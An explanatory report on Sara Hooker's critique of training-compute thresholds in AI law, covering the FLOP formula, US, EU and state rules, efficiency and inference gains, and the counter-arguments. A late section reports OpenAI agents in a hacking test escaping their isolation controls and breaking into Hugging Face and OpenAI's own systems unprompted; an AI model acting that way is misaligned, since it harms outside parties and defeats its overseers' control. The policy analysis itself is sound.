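# Sara Hooker's critique of compute thresholds as a proxy for AI risk

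## Compute thresholds and Hooker's case against them

Some of the first laws on advanced AI sort models by how much arithmetic was used to train them. If training a model took more than a set number of operations, known as a compute threshold, the developer has to report to a government, test the model or publish safety plans. Developers of models below the threshold are mostly exempt from these duties. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (July 2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the amount of arithmetic is a poor and unstable guide to the danger a model poses, and that thresholds as governments had written them were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

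### What the number counts

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts its training data well. Each adjustment takes a great many additions and multiplications, mostly on floating-point numbers, which can have a fractional part. One such addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations performed during training.

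Training compute is a total number of operations, not a speed. The two are easy to confuse because chip makers advertise speeds in FLOP per second. The US executive order discussed below used both: it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs fall well short of that maximum and take longer.

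Nobody needs to count the operations one by one. For language models of the usual design, researchers use an approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing a token through the model takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

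Training a model with 8 billion parameters, the size of Meta's Llama 3 8B, on 15 trillion tokens of text takes C ≈ 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. That is roughly a fourteenth of 10^25 and less than a hundredth of 10^26, the two main thresholds discussed below. With the same number of tokens, a model would need about 110 billion parameters to reach 10^25 and about 1.1 trillion to reach 10^26.

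The formula has no term for the quality of the training text, for safety training, or for what people do with the finished model. Two models with the same N and D get the same C even if one is far more capable or dangerous than the other.

### Thresholds, caps and the laws in question

In this report, a compute threshold triggers duties, while a compute cap would forbid training above a given amount. Hooker's essay is about thresholds that bring reporting and scrutiny, so anyone who uses its argument for or against a cap is extending it beyond what she wrote about.

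The harm done by a poorly chosen threshold depends on what the threshold triggers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), which grants Hooker's point that compute can be a poor proxy for risk, distinguishes registration requirements from limits on deployment. A company that is wrongly required to register does some unnecessary paperwork. A rule that keeps developers from deploying certain models needs careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that regulators can change over time. A ban on training would presumably need at least the same safeguards.

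The American threshold came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued on October 30, 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to collect reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (Federal Register, 2023). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Companies had to disclose ongoing and planned training, their security measures, and the results of safety tests, including tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain. The provisions did not prohibit training any model. Both thresholds applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions for reporting, which the order said should be updated regularly.

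The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower. Under the Act's text, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models "with systemic risk". The Commission can also place a model in that class for its capabilities or impact, whatever its training compute. A further paragraph, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. So neither number was quite as rigid in law as the word "hard-coded", which Hooker uses throughout, might suggest, though an official still had to act to change either one.

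The American order is gone. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) records. The European line stands, and 10^26 has survived in state law:

- California's statute, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
- New York uses the same definition in its RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), with effect from January 1, 2027.
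- Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), and adds yearly independent audits from 2028.

All three laws put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. None of them limits how much compute a developer may use. New York's law comes closest, because it bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs.

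### The essay and its conclusions

When the essay came out, Hooker headed Cohere For AI, the research lab of Cohere, a company that develops language models. The same month, Cohere published a companion paper for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), which relies heavily on the essay. The critique therefore came from inside the industry that the thresholds regulate, and some of the small models that Hooker cites as outperforming larger ones are Cohere's own. That is a reason to check the evidence with some care. However, Hooker sought comments from people who disagreed with one another about thresholds, and thanks Lennart Heim among them. Two months before the essay, Heim and Leonie Koessler had defended compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) as imperfect but among the key tools available.

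Hooker begins by arguing that a government facing a risk must work out where the danger comes from and then respond in proportion. Medieval Europe failed at the first task with the plague, because nobody knew what spread it. In London in 1666, the authorities understood fires but hesitated to respond. Hooker then asks whether compute, measured in FLOP, is a meaningful measure of an AI model's risk, and whether a fixed compute threshold is an effective response to that risk.

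The questions can come apart. Compute might be a decent measure today and a fixed number still a bad rule, if the right place for the line keeps shifting. Hooker's answer to both is close to no, though the essay leaves room for compute as one measure among several. It reaches five conclusions:

1. The relationship between compute and risk is changing quickly. Small models keep improving through techniques that add little to training compute, and a finished model can do more when it gets extra computation at the time of use (inference compute).
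2. Researchers are not good at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so it is hard to tell whether any given threshold is in the right place.
3. Laws need to specify much more exactly which operations count. Otherwise developers can game the total.
4. Governments should be open about which risks worry them and where they are spending their limited resources.
5. A fixed number is likely to fail when the thing it measures keeps moving. Hooker would prefer a threshold that adjusts itself each year, alongside an index of several measures.

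Hooker's most technical complaint is that training compute is hard to count. Some models, known as mixtures of experts, send each piece of text through only part of the network. Hooker would count the training of every part, but the policies of the time did not clearly say whether to. Developers also further train models that others have released, which splits the total compute between companies. Other products chain several models together, and it was unclear whether the threshold applied to each model or to the whole system.

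The American order counted integer operations as well as floating-point ones, but the European text mentions only floating-point operations, so a developer using low-precision integer arithmetic might avoid the European threshold. A developer could also avoid the American order's 10^23 threshold for biology by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data, which would leave the model subject to the general 10^26 threshold instead. Hooker cites Goodhart's law here, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

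Later legislators closed part of this gap. California's count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes made after the original training run. New York copied the wording, and the Illinois Senate did the same in the version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* it passed. The definitions still give no rule for mixtures of experts or for chains of models.

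New York's amendment left its law more open to Hooker's criticism in one respect. The original act also covered any model made by knowledge distillation from a frontier model, which means training a new model on a stronger one's outputs. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed this clause, along with a test based on a training cost of $100 million. Hooker lists distillation among the techniques that raise performance without raising the training compute total. A small model distilled from a large one now falls outside New York's definition unless its own training passes 10^26.

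### Did anyone justify the numbers?

Hooker objects that no policy had explained why its threshold was 10^25 or 10^26 rather than some other number. She accepts that some harms grow with scale. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text, and they memorize more of the rare material in their training data, which can leak private information. But these effects appear in models far below either threshold. In mid-2024, no deployed model met the American threshold, and only a handful stood to be affected by the European one. Hooker concluded from this that the policies were aimed at feared future models and neglected harms from the models people were already using.

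The charge holds up against the American order. The relevant section states two thresholds and gives no reason for either. The biology threshold looked doubtful almost at once. By the time Hooker wrote, a protein model called xTrimoPGLM had exceeded it about sixfold, and Hooker saw no sign that this model, or others approaching the threshold, was decidedly riskier than earlier ones.

The European case is less clear-cut. A companion paper from Cohere, Hooker's employer, quotes the European Commission's explanation that the capabilities of models above the line "are not yet well enough understood" and could pose systemic risks. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) later described 10^25 as an initial figure meant to capture the most advanced models. That is a reason to draw a line near the top of the field, but it isn't the kind of evidence Hooker was asking for,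 which would show that danger begins at 10^25 and not at, say, a third of that.

An obvious reply to the point about future models is that the thresholds were meant as a precaution. A government that wants early warning of systems nobody has studied yet will set the threshold at or above the best current models, and it should expect few or no models to exceed it at first. The Commission's explanation amounts to this. The American order is also consistent with this, since it covered planned training, although its stated aim was the availability of "safe, reliable, and effective AI" and it never gave precaution as the reason for its numbers. California's statute, which came after the essay, is more explicit: according to its findings, reporting helps the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge".

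Hooker had already called the thresholds precautionary, so the reply does not raise anything the essay missed. Her objection was that precautionary rules on climate or public health rest on a weighing of scientific evidence, and that these numbers did not. How much evidence a precautionary number needs is still in dispute. A reporting duty that falls on a few rich companies probably doesn't need very much, but a cap would be harder to defend on the same basis.

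Hooker also warned that the first thresholds set tend to persist, citing the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian on the "signaling power" of the order's initial values. Later events support this warning. The order lasted less than fifteen months, but three states have since written its general threshold into law. California will review its definition every year from 2027, but the reviewers must consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, which may well keep the threshold unchanged.

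The observation that no model had crossed the American threshold is now out of date. By July 2026 a handful of models had passed 10^26, according to Crowell & Moring, who cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave median forecasts of 81 models above 10^26 and 165 above 10^25 by the end of 2028, enough to strain the agencies that have to check them. Hooker had warned that a threshold could be so high that it is "decorative" or so low that it covers too many models. If the projections are roughly right, 10^26 will have gone from the first problem to something like the second in about six years without anyone changing it.

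## Why training compute is an unstable guide to capability

A fixed compute threshold becomes less reliable over time if the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year, which Hooker argues has been happening for a long time. She worries about risk, but most of her argument concerns capability, because she reasons that if compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, it is an even worse guide to the harm the model might cause.

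### Getting more from the same operations

The simplest improvement is better data. Text from the web is full of duplicates and junk, and a model trained on forty copies of the same page uses compute on every copy. Developers can remove duplicates, prune examples that teach the model little, or prioritize the most useful ones. This lowers D, the number of tokens in the 6ND formula, and so reduces training compute, ideally without hurting performance.

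Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimated how much compute it would take to match the gains from better data and model recipes. They trained small models using different combinations of public recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP of training compute, the improvement in data since 2019 had the same effect as a 12-fold increase in compute, and the improvement in recipes had the same effect as a 3.7-fold increase. The gains were mostly independent, so together they equal about a 44-fold increase, or roughly 1.9-fold a year.

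But that budget is a millionth of the European threshold. Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less for large models, which have enough spare capacity to handle mediocre text. They also think that much of the work on model design went into making very large training runs possible, which an experiment on small models would not show.

Training after pretraining also improves models, and it usually takes few operations compared with pretraining. A freshly pretrained model can continue a text but isn't very good at following requests. In instruction tuning, developers train it further on requests paired with good answers. In preference training, people or other models compare answers, and the training pushes the model toward the preferred ones. Developers can also distill a stronger model into a small one.

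Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measure such gains in a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score after an improvement, and a model without the improvement would need compute C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′ / C. For InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned to follow instructions, they estimate a gain of more than 3,900 on following instructions and no gain on many other language tests. The tuning took about 0.3% of the original training compute. Training a small model on a larger one's detailed explanations gave about a tenfold gain on a range of benchmarks and took about 2.5% of the original training compute.

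A new architecture can suddenly change the relationship between compute and capability. Hooker's examples are convolutional networks, which became the dominant method for image recognition from about 2012, and the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Anyone who extrapolated from systems built before 2012 would have got the later trend wrong.

She expects another break of this kind, because present networks learn wastefully. Training typically shows a network every example equally often and minimizes its average error, so rare facts contribute little to the training signal, and learning them takes a much larger network or much longer training. New training can also overwrite what the network learned earlier. This part of the essay is a forecast and gives no date that a regulator could plan around.

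Even at a given time, the amount of compute a capable model needs depends on its field. Hooker notes that models for code and for biology typically need less than general language models. Multilingual models need more, because their languages have to share the same parameters. A single threshold could therefore include a harmless model that serves fifty languages and miss a specialized one that warrants closer scrutiny.

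### Small models that beat larger ones

Hooker used the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, to show that these techniques add up. She took the best score each day among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. The average of these daily top scores rose from 38.59% to 77.15% in two years. More and more large models also scored below the best small one. Meta's Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B, which has 22 times as many parameters.

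The models are long out of date, but there is a bigger problem with the comparison. It counts parameters, whereas the laws count operations. A small model trained on an enormous amount of text can take more compute than a large model trained on little. The 6ND formula gives:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | about 7 × 10^23 |
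| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | about 4 × 10^24 |
| BLOOM 176B | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | about 4 × 10^23 |

Llama-3 8B beat Falcon with about a fifth of the compute, so that example supports Hooker. But BLOOM, despite its size, took only about half as much compute as Llama-3 8B. Hooker compared BLOOM with Aya 23 8B, and whether that example supports her depends on how much text Aya and its base model were trained on in total. If it was more than about 8 trillion tokens, Aya also used more compute than BLOOM, and the example would only show that more compute beat less, as any defender of compute thresholds would expect.

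The leaderboard trend has the same weakness. Developers like to train small models on far more text than would make the best use of training compute, because small models are cheaper to run. Patel and Han say that even frontier models are now up to 100 times past the compute-optimal ratio of text to parameters. Some of the rise from 38.59% to 77.15% therefore probably came from extra training compute that isn't reflected in parameter counts. The leaderboard's test questions were also public, so some models may have trained on them. The trend is still likely to be real, since Patel and Han found a large gain with compute held fixed, but Hooker's figures don't show how large it was.

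### Computation at the time of use

Training compute doesn't include the computation a model does after training, when people use it. Yet a model often does better if it works through a problem step by step, or produces many answers and picks the best. It can also search documents before answering, or take in a very long prompt. Hooker points out that a user could put sensitive biological data into such a prompt, and the model could then work with it even if the data wasn't used in training.

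Hooker writes that techniques of this sort bring performance gains of "between 5x and 20x", citing Davidson and colleagues. But they measured compute-equivalent gains. A gain of 5 means that a technique improves a model's score as much as training with five times the compute would, and that improvement may be modest. Most of the techniques they surveyed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. The survey also covered fine-tuning and better data, and most of the techniques in it don't make a model much more expensive to run.

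The corrected figure is arguably worse for thresholds, because it is measured in training compute, the same unit the law uses. A 20-fold gain would lift a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the European threshold, to the level of one trained with 10^26, but only on some tasks. Davidson and colleagues warn that the gains are often narrow, and they have little confidence in any single estimate because they worked from other people's published results. Many of the techniques also work only on models that are already large enough, so training compute keeps some of its value as a guide. Davidson and colleagues chose it as their unit because they consider it a good proxy for capability.

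Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, took the argument further after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Earlier research suggested that ten times as much inference compute on a task often helps as much as 3 to 10 times as much pretraining compute. Ord turns this into a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

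If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute, the rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The model would perform about as well as one trained with 10^27 FLOP, but its training compute would still be below both the European and the American thresholds.

The survey by Davidson and colleagues gives similar rates. Step-by-step prompting used 10 times as much inference compute for a gain of more than 9-fold. Having a trained verifier choose among 100 answers to a math problem used 200 times as much for a gain of more than 26-fold. These results imply rates of at least 0.95 and 0.6, compared with Ord's 0.7.

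Ord thinks the rule has limits. With many methods of the time, more computation stopped helping beyond a certain point, so a model at the level of GPT-4 might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase. The gains are largest on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and on work that takes people a long time. The extra computation also costs money every time the model is used. But that limit was already rising when Ord wrote, as OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as the smaller o1-mini.

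Ord thinks that adding inference compute to the total wouldn't easily fix the threshold, because the total would then depend on what each user does with the model. He suggests that a law could keep the 10^26 threshold and add a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to reason at length. That rule would be more complicated, and it would be less clear which models it covers.

Ord also wrote when pretraining seemed to have stalled at about the scale of GPT-4. He acknowledged that it might recover if companies used long reasoning to produce better training text. OpenAI's pretraining did start to improve again in 2026, though it isn't clear that such text was the reason.

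### What scaling laws can forecast

To defend a particular threshold, a government would want to know which abilities appear near it. Researchers do have formulas, called scaling laws, that predict a model's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. A common form is:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the loss, N and D are parameters and tokens as before, and E is the part of the loss that remains however large N and D become. Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to models they have already trained. Under the fitted formula, loss falls smoothly as N and D grow, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

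Hooker objects that researchers have shown scaling laws to hold only for loss, while regulators care much more about whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a network. Particular abilities often improve irregularly, or appear suddenly at a scale nobody predicted. Writing code is a partial exception, improving fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute.

Even the forecasts of loss have problems. Many rest on fewer than 100 models, and researchers have had trouble replicating some under slightly different assumptions. A company planning its next training run needs only a short-range forecast, but a legislator needs one that holds for years and across several orders of magnitude, the kind Hooker thinks researchers are worst at making.

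Figures made public in late 2026 support the distinction between loss and ability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan adds that it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces what works. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

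oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, gives other cases. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, about 0.876 against 0.902, but scored only 137. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

This evidence weakens the case for loss more than the case for compute. Reinforcement learning also takes operations, and the California and New York laws include them in the total. The research group Epoch AI found that the top score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. A training compute threshold would cover the part of that difference that comes from extra training, but not the part that comes from longer reasoning during use.

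### What the companies disclosed in 2026

The most direct test of Hooker's claim would be to list the leading models with their training compute, but the large developers generally keep those numbers secret. On December 4, 2026, however, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, some of them considerably less, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). These included models that had advanced the frontier.

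McCandlish credited better algorithms with much of the recent improvement, though he still called compute an important foundation for research. He also said that regulation that relied only on a threshold of 10^26 operations had not covered an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic now favors a threshold of 10^25.

Hooker predicted in 2024 that as smaller training runs produced more capable models, some models that deserved scrutiny would fall below a fixed compute threshold. McCandlish's statement is the best evidence so far that she was right, but he gave no total for any single model, and "most" allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26. The totals do include reinforcement learning and other later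 training, according to backslashN, who cites a clarification on Twitter.

McCandlish also said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses. Nesov had guessed that the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but lowered the guess after McCandlish's statement. Projections of how many models will pass 10^26 FLOP depend on similar guesses, so they may also be too high.

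Twelve days earlier, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI had published the pretraining loss of its models back to GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

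The slow period may be more useful to Hooker's argument. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models.

The recent drop in loss is harder to interpret because METR's lines plot loss against date, not compute. If OpenAI simply trained much larger models in 2026, loss would have fallen even if a given number of operations achieved no more than before. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks something like this should be the default explanation. In that account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and did a series of larger runs. Ord has suggested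 that the curve's shape may be an artifact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this. Without the compute totals, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the drop came from efficiency.

### How fast efficiency rises

The 1.9-fold yearly gain implied by Patel and Han's results is a recent estimate with compute held fixed, but it comes from tiny models. In 2025, Ord used a broader estimate that the cost of training a GPT-4-level model falls about fourfold a year. That figure includes cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms.

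There may be no single rate to find. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress with a model in which capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × log(compute) + b

In its main estimates, better algorithms raise b. Reaching a capability c requires log(compute) = (c − b) / k, so a higher b cuts the compute required by the same factor at every level of capability. If better algorithms raise k instead, the saving is larger for more capable models. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, supposing that sending text through only part of a network improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a training run of 10^20 FLOP and fourfold in one of 10^25 FLOP.

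The evidence on whether algorithmic savings grow with scale has shifted. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that savings of this kind were negligible, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that they were very large. Developers who kept scaling up at the frontier became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while smaller developers improved at a pace much closer to that of hardware.

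If the later paper is right, small experiments can understate the gains from better model design at the frontier, even if Patel and Han are also right that such experiments overstate the gains from better data. That would somewhat weaken Hooker's conclusion. The level of capability indicated by 10^26 operations would still change quickly, but the developers with the most compute would benefit most from better algorithms, so ranking developers by compute could remain informative after a fixed threshold had become outdated.

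## Compute as a first filter, and the proposed replacements

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, the fullest defence of such thresholds, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler concede much of Hooker's case. They call training compute a crude proxy for a model's capabilities and an even cruder one for large-scale harm. They defend it only as an easy way for a regulator, which can't examine every model, to choose which ones to examine. The examination, not the compute total, should then determine what the developer has to do about the risks.

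### The case for a filter

Heim and Koessler start from the correlation between compute and capability. More compute lowers loss, lower loss tends to go with better performance, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it. People also rely more on such a model, so its failures do more harm.

Compute is also easy to count. An Nvidia A100 chip can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take 40,000 chips about thirteen weeks. A developer has to plan a run of that size, so it knows the approximate total before training starts, early enough for a government to ask about security. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check the total without seeing the model or its data. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also spares universities and small firms.

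Heim and Koessler accept that estimates of risk and tests of capability would track danger better, but neither is available that early. Nor is the number of users, which nobody knows before release. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after California's governor vetoed an earlier safety bill, SB 1047, argues that without some filter, every new model would need expensive tests for dangerous capabilities, which startups would be least able to afford.

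The article also argues that the filter should select the largest training runs because the next generation of models might have dangerous abilities that no model has yet, such as giving real help with building a biological weapon. If such abilities come from scale, they should appear first in the models trained with the most compute. A government could therefore set the threshold just above the compute used for the current generation, test any model that crosses it, and raise the threshold if the tests find nothing.

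Pistillo and colleagues, in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* (2025), want the threshold to trigger reports and tests, and they want the law to include a way to update it. They also think compute could matter in court where no statute mentions it, because a judge might treat a very large training run as a sign that the developer should have foreseen some harm.

Pistillo and colleagues use some of the same evidence as Hooker and reach a different conclusion, though I see no contradiction between the two. Early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Hooker concludes from surprises like this that nobody can say where a threshold belongs, while Pistillo and colleagues see them as a reason to watch the largest models closely.

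### Comparing models across years and within one

Much of the dispute arises because the two sides compare different models. Hooker compares a small model from 2024 with a much larger one from 2023 and finds that the small one performs better. Her critics compare models from a single year, whose developers know roughly the same methods, and find that those trained with the most compute perform best. If efficiency rises at about the same rate for everyone, both sides are right, and compute still ranks each year's models fairly well.

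In a later version of their paper, Heim and Koessler reply to Hooker by name. They agree that she raises relevant problems but say that she lacks nuance about what thresholds are for and describes the existing rules inaccurately. Their complaint is partly fair, since both the American and the European rules allowed for updates and neither used compute alone to decide whether a company could release a model. Heim and Koessler also accept that a model trained with little compute can be dangerous, and that a fixed threshold becomes less meaningful as algorithms improve. Hooker would keep compute as one measure among several.

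They still disagree about how well compute ranks models released in the same year, and here the evidence has moved in Hooker's favor. In 2024, Transformer wrote that the leading language models had consistently been the ones with the most compute. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws were relying on this pattern just as companies were turning to long reasoning instead of more pretraining. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and o3 within a few months of each other in 2025, and o3 scored higher despite its weaker pretraining. Anthropic has also disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that the most capable model of the year had the largest training run.

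Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* gives an economic reason to expect more of this. American banking law regulates banks more strictly as they grow, but banks generally want to grow anyway. Developers, by contrast, already want to cut compute because it costs money, and a threshold gives them one more reason. Heim and Koessler reply, correctly, that gradual efficiency gains aren't circumvention, but the model still ends up below the threshold.

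### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced, and nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. They got around the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

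California said this event didn't meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, though a law on frontier AI might be expected to cover it (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). "Threshold" could refer to the line of 10^26 operations for frontier models, whose developers must file reports, or to the requirement that the event be a "critical safety incident".

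The definition of an incident was probably enough to exclude the break-in. It covers deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights or loss of control of a frontier model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, if this shows materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior. OpenAI's account describes compromised computers but no casualties. A lawyer could argue that the deception case applied because OpenAI was testing for hacking, not escape, but the state evidently didn't read the law that way.

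It is harder to establish whether the compute threshold would also have excluded the incident. McCandlish's remark about the 10^26 threshold suggests that it would have, but confirming this would require the training compute totals for the OpenAI models involved. In November, California published its own recommendations (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They include broader incident reporting, which would address the definition, and baseline standards for all AI developers, which could cover models below the threshold. The state therefore seems to want to fix both the definition and the threshold, though it has not attributed the gap to either.

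If only the definition was at fault, the filter may have selected the right models and the second stage may have failed to prevent the incident. Heim and Koessler's design depends on both stages, so a good filter attached to narrow duties achieves little. If the models were also below 10^26, the case is a direct example of what Hooker warned about. In either case, the incident weakens Hyperdimensional's argument that a threshold covering only the largest companies adds little because those companies already take safety seriously. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, drew a similar conclusion and asked California to strengthen the law after the break-in, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

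California also acted without relying on the threshold. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state sued OpenAI on November 16, and that the attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices. Pistillo and colleagues thought compute might help a court decide whether harm was foreseeable, but here the state pointed to security.

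### What counts as an operation

Even if compute is a good first filter, regulators need a definite total to compare with the threshold, and Hooker argues that the laws leave this total under-specified. Suppose a mixture-of-experts model has 1 trillion parameters, uses only 50 billion of them for any one token, and trains on 20 trillion tokens. The 6ND formula gives 6 × 10^24 FLOP if N counts only the active parameters and 1.2 × 10^26 if it counts all of them, so the choice determines whether the model falls below both the European and American thresholds or above both.

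The chips perform close to the lower number of operations, so a regulator who relies on the model's published size could overestimate its compute by a factor of 20. Estimating compute gets harder if the developer trained the experts separately, perhaps starting from existing models, and joined them later.

Chips can multiply low-precision numbers much faster than high-precision ones, but the thresholds count each multiplication as one operation. Two runs with the same total can therefore differ a lot in cost, which weakens the link between compute and a developer's resources. Heim and Koessler would count operations of every type, which would also close the gap in the European rules for integer arithmetic.

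Compute thresholds are also hard to apply when a model is trained in stages. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and releases it, and another adds 4 × 10^24, the result is above the European threshold although neither company crossed it alone. SB 1047 partly addressed this by treating a fine-tuned version as a new model if the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10^25 operations. Merged models are even harder to handle. Hyperdimensional describes how the Japanese company Sakana AI combined existing open models into one that outperformed each of them, with very little new compute. For products that chain several models together, Heim and Koessler acknowledge that there is no agreed boundary between a model and a system.

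They are less worried about the details of counting, because the compute of the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, a twofold error equals six months of growth. This is a reasonable answer to small errors, but the factor of 20 above would equal more than two years of growth.

Their advice to count only pretraining compute has held up less well. They gave it because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of. Reinforcement learning has since become a major source of capability, so a count that excluded it would miss the compute behind some of the largest recent gains. The EU already counts later training and the compute used to generate synthetic training data.

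The proposed legal fixes mostly count more of the compute used in training. A law can count every stage of training, regardless of who carried it out or which number format it used. It can also include a clause covering models that match the capabilities of those above the threshold, as some versions of SB 1047 did. The publication Transformer calls this clause "a bit of a fudge", since someone still has to measure capability.

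### Letting the line move

Hooker proposes replacing a fixed threshold with one that moves each year, for example to cover the top 5 to 10 percent of models by compute. This would keep the number of regulated models manageable. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning forecast that the fixed thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 would cover 165 and 81 models by the end of 2028, while a threshold set at one tenth of the largest training run to date would cover about 14 to 16 a year.

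The handful of models above 10^26 in July 2026 is still far below Kumar and Manning's forecast of 81. If there were between five and eight, the count would have to double every seven to nine months to reach 81 in time. That isn't impossible, but if developers keep getting more from smaller training runs, the count may grow more slowly than forecast.

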